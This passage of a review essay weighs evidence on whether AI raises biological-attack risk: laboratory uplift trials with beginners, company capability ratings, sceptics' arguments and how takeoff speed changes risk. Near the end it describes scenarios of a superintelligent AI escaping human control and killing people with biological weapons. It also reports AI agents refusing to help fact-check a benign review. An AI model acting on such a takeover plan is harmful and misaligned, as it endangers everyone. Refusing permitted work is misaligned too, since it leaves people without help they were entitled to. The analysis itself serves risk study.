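Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage in the AI group than in the internet group. 69% of the AI group kept cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the chance of success or reduced it by about a quarter.

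This was much less than the gain of 15 percentage points that experts and superforecasters had predicted. They had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. Forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would do well on virology questions and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. The overestimate is a reason to suspect that the risk estimates based on test scores are too high.

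The trial also suggests that AI in mid-2025 probably fell short of Righetti's laboratory condition, a gain of ten percentage points. By a standard calculation, the 95% range for the true difference between the groups runs from about ten points worse with AI to seven points better. The comparison is rough, because Righetti's condition concerns graduates and a complete piece of work, whereas most participants were students doing simplified, separate tasks. Participants also didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain their own materials.

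### Why did high test scores not lead to success?

The models available to participants included o3, which had already matched the best team of virologists on the test. Access to a model that scored this well was not enough to make beginners competent laboratory workers.

Hong and colleagues suggest that this is partly because experts write the test questions. Experts know which details to mention and can tell when an answer is wrong, but a beginner may ask a vague question and follow bad advice. The people who used AI most were no more successful at growing cells than those who used it least. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture, although one might have shown the model a problem they didn't know how to describe.

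Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. During the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Hong and colleagues write that researchers have rarely studied whether high scores lead to better laboratory work. Their sources for this include the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Turner (2026), a data scientist who has worked in biodefence, introduces a review of how far the usual measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*.

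*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the Active Site trial, suggests that the models' own mistakes were an important part of the explanation. It draws on participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models, and focuses on one task, in which people had to choose the right materials and method on a computer before they started work by hand.

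In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right materials, but only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that beginners lacked practical skill. According to the notebooks, however, only 29 people had used materials and a method that could have worked. That raises the success rate to 41%, so the practical work was less of an obstacle than it had seemed.

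Rodriguez and colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice about this choice. Models from 2026 no longer make the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12.

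That is probably too optimistic, because people who made the right choice may also have been more careful in the laboratory. It also covers only one task of several. Still, the reanalysis makes the 2025 trial a poor guide to what beginners could do with today's models. A new trial would be much better evidence than either the old result or a higher test score.

Automated laboratories could also reduce the need for practical skill, though people still have to set them up and supply them. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments. People built it, prepared its materials and dealt with some equipment failures. Turner notes that the work doesn't show beginners could use such a laboratory for anything dangerous.

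### What have AI companies found in 2026?

The leading companies now act as though the first effect is real. In September, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5 and added that it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, the company's level for models that could help beginners with known threats.

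Companies use these ratings to decide how strictly to protect a model, so it makes sense for them to assume the worst when the evidence is unclear. The ratings don't measure how many beginners would succeed, and a model rated CB-1 could still provide much less uplift than Righetti's scenario requires.

Evidence about the second effect comes from exercises with experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company released in November. Participants worked on one of two research problems, about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5.

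The model made participants more than seven times as fast, assuming they used all 16 hours (two working days). But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing research and analysing data but bad at judging which ideas were new and which technical details were important. It concluded that Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2.

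Mowshowitz agrees with that conclusion but objects that Anthropic hasn't explained what score would have changed it. This is a weakness in the method, because if each model is only slightly better than the last and nobody has fixed a limit in advance, a company could cross the threshold without noticing.

OpenAI's tests gave similar results. Two leading pandemic experts tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards and found that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new and threatening ideas, as quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In another test, the model had to run several weeks of harmless laboratory work in a simulation, but OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying. SecureBio, an outside tester, describes the model in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) as highly capable, with mixed changes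 from earlier models "rather than a distinct step change in biological capabilities".

In both companies' tests, AI made experts faster but not much more inventive. Similarly, in tests of AI research, models are much better at improving a known measure than at choosing a new direction. The second effect therefore still seems small, though faster experts can try more ideas.

Publicly available models are more restricted than the ones experts tested. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, to everyone. It gives Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions, only to organisations it has approved. Such safeguards also hinder harmless work. When Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in his review of biosecurity research, nearly every model he tried refused at some point, and he finished the checking himself.

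### The sceptics' case

Some experts regard warnings about AI and bioterrorism as speculative. They can point out that biological attacks have been very rare, even though many people already have the necessary training. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could engineer a virus without help from AI, and almost none of them try. If attacks are rare mainly because so few people want to carry them out, then training more people raises the risk less than it seems to.

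Righetti already accounts for this argument by assuming that only a tiny fraction of capable people would try in any year. But nobody knows how large that fraction is among people who would become capable only because of AI. If these people tried half as often as he assumes, the yearly risk would rise to about 0.6% instead of 1.0%. The risk would stay close to its original level only if they were far less dangerous than he thinks.

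Sceptics also argue that biology depends on *tacit knowledge*, practical know-how that people gain by doing experiments and can't easily put into words. The low success rates in the Active Site trial support this argument. Scientists at SecureBio disagree. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that inexperience offers weak protection and that biosecurity professionals risk relying on it too much. The trial also gives them some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI, far more than the researchers had expected.

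No published trial has shown AI greatly increasing a beginner's chance of completing this kind of work, as the sceptics say. But their best evidence comes from tests of mid-2025 models, and the reanalysis gives a specific reason to expect better results from newer ones. One participant at the Federation of American Scientists meeting complained that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022. The meeting's report warns against assuming either that impressive answers lead to real capability or that today's obstacles will last.

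A few years without an attack wouldn't settle whether AI has raised the risk. Even if AI had already raised the rate of attacks to one every 19 years, as Righetti's higher estimate implies, there would be about a 76% chance of no attacks in the next five years.

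## Does a faster takeoff raise or lower biological risk?

A faster takeoff would shorten the period in which people could use AI to start an epidemic but AI couldn't yet prevent one. It would also leave governments less time to stockpile vaccines, clean the air in buildings and check orders for synthetic DNA. The overall effect on risk depends on how dangerous each year becomes and whether anything ends the dangerous period.

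### The window argument

Some people want to build superintelligence soon because they expect it to protect humanity from engineered diseases. An online essay, *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), argues against this. According to the essay, nobody today knows how to make a disease that would kill everyone, but people would probably learn within the next hundred years even without AI. If AI fitted a hundred years of progress in biology into ten, they could know by 2036.

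This could happen even if every AI refused to help with weapons. Refusals may stop someone who asks an AI for instructions, but ordinary research would still add to public knowledge. The author doubts that AI could advance biology while keeping only the dangerous parts secret.

In the author's view, biological risk rises when AI starts to speed up biology and falls again only when a superintelligence controls science so completely that nobody can misuse it. The shorter this period is, the less biological risk people face, but the less time they have to make sure the superintelligence will do what they want.

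Several commenters reject the idea that only total control could close the window. One objects that the essay assumes AI will speed up biology but not the institutions that manage it. Another cites computer security, where defenders who get a powerful model first can fix flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to Claude Mythos about two months before it released Fable to the public.

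SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls this an ad hoc success that depended on one company's choice. It predicts that dangerous biological abilities will be harder to recognise, because causing harm also takes laboratory work and a model's help can increase gradually. Defenders would also need longer to respond, because vaccines can't be distributed overnight the way software fixes can.

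A third commenter accepts most of the argument but points out that people can choose what AI does as well as how fast it improves. Developers could train narrow systems to watch for new diseases or help governments spot dangerous research. The commenter thinks that such monitoring could gain a lot of time, though probably not an unlimited amount, and that it would need checks to prevent abuse.

These replies are most convincing for epidemics that would not cause human extinction, because good defences can make such epidemics rare without anyone controlling all of science. The replies are less reassuring about a disease that could kill everyone, because defences against it would have to work every time.

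### How much does a shorter window help?

A longer window raises the chance of at least one epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance over *n* years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula as an illustration, not a forecast. It starts from 1.5% a year, the median expert's estimate for a world in which AI matches a top team of virologists.

| Length of window | Yearly risk | Chance of at least one epidemic |
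|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.5% | 14% |
| 2 years | 1.5% | 3% |
| 2 years | 7.5% | 14% |
| 10 years, because nothing closes it sooner | 7.5% | 54% |

Shortening the dangerous period from ten years to two reduces the total biological risk only if the yearly risk rises less than about fivefold. If each dangerous discovery adds a fixed amount of risk, making the same discoveries in two years makes each year five times as dangerous, and the total stays the same. If the risk depends mainly on how many people want to carry out an attack, a faster takeoff lowers the total, because it doesn't necessarily create more of them. If defences can't keep up, the yearly risk could rise more than fivefold, which would increase the total.

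The 1.5% starting figure could be much too high. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. A lower figure would reduce all the totals but barely change the fivefold break-even point.

The essay's trade-off depends more on how deadly the epidemics are. In Righetti's model, a typical epidemic kills about 2.5 million people, so cutting the chance of one from 14% to 3% would save about 275,000 lives on average. If losing control of AI killed everyone, raising the chance of that by one percentage point would kill about 80 million people on average. Rushing to superintelligence to avoid epidemics of this size would therefore do far more harm than good if it made losing control even slightly more likely. Rushing could be worthwhile only to avoid diseases that threatened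 a large part of humanity, and the risk of those is the hardest to estimate.

### Defences that take years to build

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that almost all the AI leaders it asks in private name the same fear, a deadly disease that spreads too quietly and quickly to stop. They worry that AI could help someone make one before governments and companies have good ways to detect and prevent it. A fast takeoff makes this more likely because AI can speed up designing defences more easily than building them.

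Vaccines, for example, can take much longer to test and distribute than to design. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, but trials and approval took most of 2020, and half of the world's people had not had a first dose by autumn 2021. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccines, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would require factories and trial networks to be in place before the outbreak begins.

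A disease spreads from person to person, so an attacker doesn't need a factory to produce more of it. *On AI Doom*, a personal blog post, says COVID-19 cases doubled every three days early in the American epidemic. At that rate, cases multiply about a thousandfold in a month. Moulange writes in *Securing the Interface* that defenders are also at a disadvantage because billions of doses cost far more than one vial of something dangerous, and because they have to prepare for many diseases when an attacker needs only one.

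Stockpiles can fill part of the gap if someone pays for them in advance. According to *On AI Doom*, the managers of America's emergency medical stockpile asked for $1 billion before COVID-19, mostly for anthrax and smallpox vaccines, and Congress gave them $700 million. AI could recommend better purchases, but it couldn't make up for a failure to buy masks in advance.

Cleaner indoor air would help against almost any airborne disease, including one that nobody has identified. Filters and germ-killing lamps already exist, so the delay comes from installing them. If a country fitted 5% of its buildings each year, it would have covered 10% of them after a two-year takeoff and 50% after a ten-year one. Disease surveillance has a similar delay. AI can analyse sewage samples quickly, but someone has to set up the sampling sites and laboratories first.

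Even a fairly cheap defence like DNA screening can be slow to arrive. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for laws requiring companies to screen synthetic DNA orders, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). On November 5 the US government issued a narrower policy. Researchers with federal funding will have to buy from approved suppliers, who must check both customers and orders (Wang, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report).

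The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, until about October 2027. In the *AI 2027* scenario, takeoff starts in March 2027 and ends that December, so the rules would take full effect only two months before it ends. Even then, they wouldn't cover researchers without federal funding or laboratories in other countries, and the agency responsible may not get enough money to do the work.

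NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend screening to everyone. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles but thinks foreign suppliers might adopt American rules to keep access to the American market. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio a target of having more than 80% of suppliers screen orders and customers by 2030. That would be soon enough for many gradual takeoffs, but too late for a fast one that began next year.

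Suppose a set of defences takes four years to build and then cuts the yearly risk by 90%. If work on them starts when takeoff does, the total risk over a ten-year takeoff at 1.5% a year falls from 14% to about 7%. In a two-year takeoff at 7.5% a year, the defences are not ready in time and the total stays at 14%. If governments had started building four years before takeoff, the total would be about 1.5% in both cases. Starting early therefore reduces the risk more when takeoff is fast.

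Some defences can be put in place more quickly. AI companies can tighten access to a model or update its safeguards within days, although they can't recall a model once someone has published its weights. The Federation of American Scientists reports that experts at its meeting favoured several layers of protection, from safeguards on AI models to preparations that reduce the harm when prevention fails. With several layers, people still have some protection if one is delayed.

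A gradual takeoff also gives people time to reduce risk by learning from accidents and failed attacks, but they may not use it. One of the essay's commenters argues that the United States is less ready for a pandemic than before COVID-19, because people trust health authorities less and governments have cut budgets.

### Risks of a state and risks of a step

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk that respond differently to speed. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a *state risk*, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, comes from being in a particular situation and grows with the time spent there. A *step risk* comes from moving into a new situation, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes.

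Some biological risk builds up over time, and some comes from particular actions. If thousands of people are able to make a dangerous virus, every additional year gives them another chance to do it. This is a state risk, and the shorter the period in which they can do it, the lower the risk. If researchers carry out a new kind of experiment that could cause an outbreak, the risk comes from the experiment itself, and doing it five years earlier doesn't make it safer.

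*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction to losing control of AI. Slower development adds months of state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, unless people use the extra time to make AI safer. In Gan's main example, a company that delays development and puts its spare computing power into safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. The 75% is a guess by the AI Futures Project, and the result depends on safety research being productive enough, which nobody has measured. Still, the principle also applies to biology, where the extra time could go into vaccines and screening.

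According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group discussion of his book, Bostrom originally thought that the risks that build up while we wait for AI (state risks) were low compared with the one-time risk of creating it (a step risk), which was a reason not to hurry. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he is more favourable to speed, but he considers only the interests of people alive today. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

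Protection from biological weapons adds little to this argument. Bostrom's main concern is the 170,000 people who die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, whom superintelligence might save. Righetti estimates 14,000 expected deaths a *year* from biological attacks if AI becomes more capable and no safeguards are added, which is less than a tenth of that daily figure. Bostrom's pause could also make biosecurity more urgent, since it would come when AI could already help attackers but people were not yet using superintelligence for defence.

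### Can faster progress make humanity safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make the most careful case for speed. They study existential catastrophes, which would kill everyone or do equally complete and permanent harm. In their first model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. The total risk, *X*, is

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Here *A* is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly risk at that level, and Ȧ is how fast technology advances. The chance of survival is e^(−X), where X is the total risk added up over time. If society moves through a dangerous range of technology twice as fast, it spends half as long there, so that range adds half as much to X.

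A sudden jump past the range eliminates the risk of passing through it, even if the yearly risk is higher just after the jump than just before. In one example, society skips ten years of progress at a time when the yearly risk is about 0.1%. This raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from roughly 65%.

The model is a challenge to part of the window argument. In the essay's comparison, 2036 is more dangerous with AI than without further AI progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would also count the risk in all later years. If people would eventually acquire the dangerous knowledge anyway, slower progress postpones the risk and could make the dangerous period last longer.

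But the model assumes that technology eventually becomes safe. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain in the long run, however fast technology advances. The model also assumes that dangerous and protective technologies advance together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that supporting vaccines while discouraging technology for engineering diseases could reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all technology.

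A faster takeoff can raise biological risk if protection can't speed up with it. Suppose the yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as (1 + t)⁻² however fast technology advances. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total risk over all future years is 2, which gives a 14% chance of survival. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Protection that depends on vaccine factories and stockpiles resembles this case when AI speeds up biology but not construction.

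Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, because people with plenty of money lose little by giving some up and have a better future to protect. The yearly risk can therefore rise at first and then fall as people become richer, a pattern called a *Kuznets curve*. For biology, this could mean countries become rich enough to put clean air systems in every building. In a fast takeoff, however, dangerous knowledge could arrive years before the extra income.

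In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected to an earlier version of this work, arguing that rivalry can matter more than wealth. A country that fears conquest may develop dangerous technology however rich it is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their result could weaken or reverse if governments choose bad policies. The shortage of money for pandemic preparedness suggests this limitation is serious.

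Some risk comes from making discoveries. Suppose ten experiments each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is about 10% whether scientists do one a year or all ten in the same year. If doing them together overwhelms safety inspectors and doubles the risk of each, the total rises to about 18%. If one set of precautions can protect all ten, doing them together could be safer. Monitoring sewage for new diseases, for example, covers every laboratory in the area at once, but each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment.

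In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually positive and may be high. This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress forever, but it doesn't show that a takeoff lasting a few months would be safer than one lasting ten years, because the best rate depends on how quickly defences can improve.

A policy of *differential technological development* aims to have protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that even a few years of this could be valuable if transformative AI is near, and that it could involve directing scientists' efforts rather than slowing science down. The policy requires deciding which technologies favour defence. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*,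 wants governments and funders to identify them within important fields and develop some of them first or faster. Vaccine factories and air filters are fairly safe choices. General biological research is harder to classify, since the same discovery could help both defence and attack.

### Superintelligence as defender or attacker

A superintelligence that did what people wanted could be the best defence against engineered diseases. Bostrom suggests it could counter new biological weapons and help countries avoid war. It might design treatments for a new disease in hours and organise thousands of factories to make them. But people would have to build those factories, or let it build them, before it could stop a large outbreak.

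The window essay argues that preventing every possible attack would require AI to control all of science, or even all of society. Few people would accept that much control to prevent a rare epidemic. A superintelligence could remove most of the danger without such control by quickly detecting outbreaks and supplying vaccines.

A superintelligence could also be the attacker. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, a superintelligent AI decides that people are in its way and kills them with biological weapons in 2030. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also describes a rogue AI that escapes human control and develops such weapons. Neither safeguards against human misuse of AI nor the rarity of human terrorists would protect much against this. Defences such as clean air and surveillance would still help, but a superintelligence might find ways around them.

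This danger is much more speculative than a person misusing AI. It requires an AI that far exceeds the best experts, wants people dead or doesn't care whether they die, and can act in the physical world without anyone stopping it. No such system exists, and this year's models still struggle to produce new and dangerous biological ideas in expert tests. A researcher writing in Scientific American reports that an AI would need four separate capabilities to cause human extinction, but considers it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

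An AI that planned to kill everyone would also have a practical reason to wait until robots could run power stations and make chips, because otherwise it would soon stop working. A takeoff driven by software could therefore leave a period in which AI was far cleverer than people but still needed them. In *AI 2027*, the attack comes more than two years after AI becomes superintelligent. However, an AI that made mistakes or didn't care about its own survival might not wait.

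### The three paths compared

The table's last row uses the earlier illustrative figures. For a plateau, it is based on 30 years at an annual risk of either 1.5% or 0.4%. The lower figure is the median expert's estimate with strict precautions against a particular AI capability.

| | Fast takeoff | Gradual takeoff | Near-human plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk from people | Could rise very quickly | Rises more slowly and could fall as defences improve | Depends mainly on access to AI and continuing progress in biology |
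| Physical defences | Mostly those that already exist | Time to build many of them | Time to build nearly all, if governments keep paying |
| Chance to learn from warnings | Very little | Good, if people act on them | Good, but attention may fade |
| Superintelligence | Could soon protect people or attack them | The same, with longer to make it safe | Neither protects nor attacks |
| Chance of at least one large epidemic | 3% to 14% in two years | 7% to 14% in ten years | 11% to 36% in 30 years |

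The totals cover different periods, so a fast takeoff isn't necessarily the safest path even though its figures are lower. If superintelligence ends the danger after two years, the 30-year risk on that path stays at 3% to 14%. If it doesn't, and the yearly risk remains 7.5%, the chance of at least one large epidemic within 30 years is about 90%.
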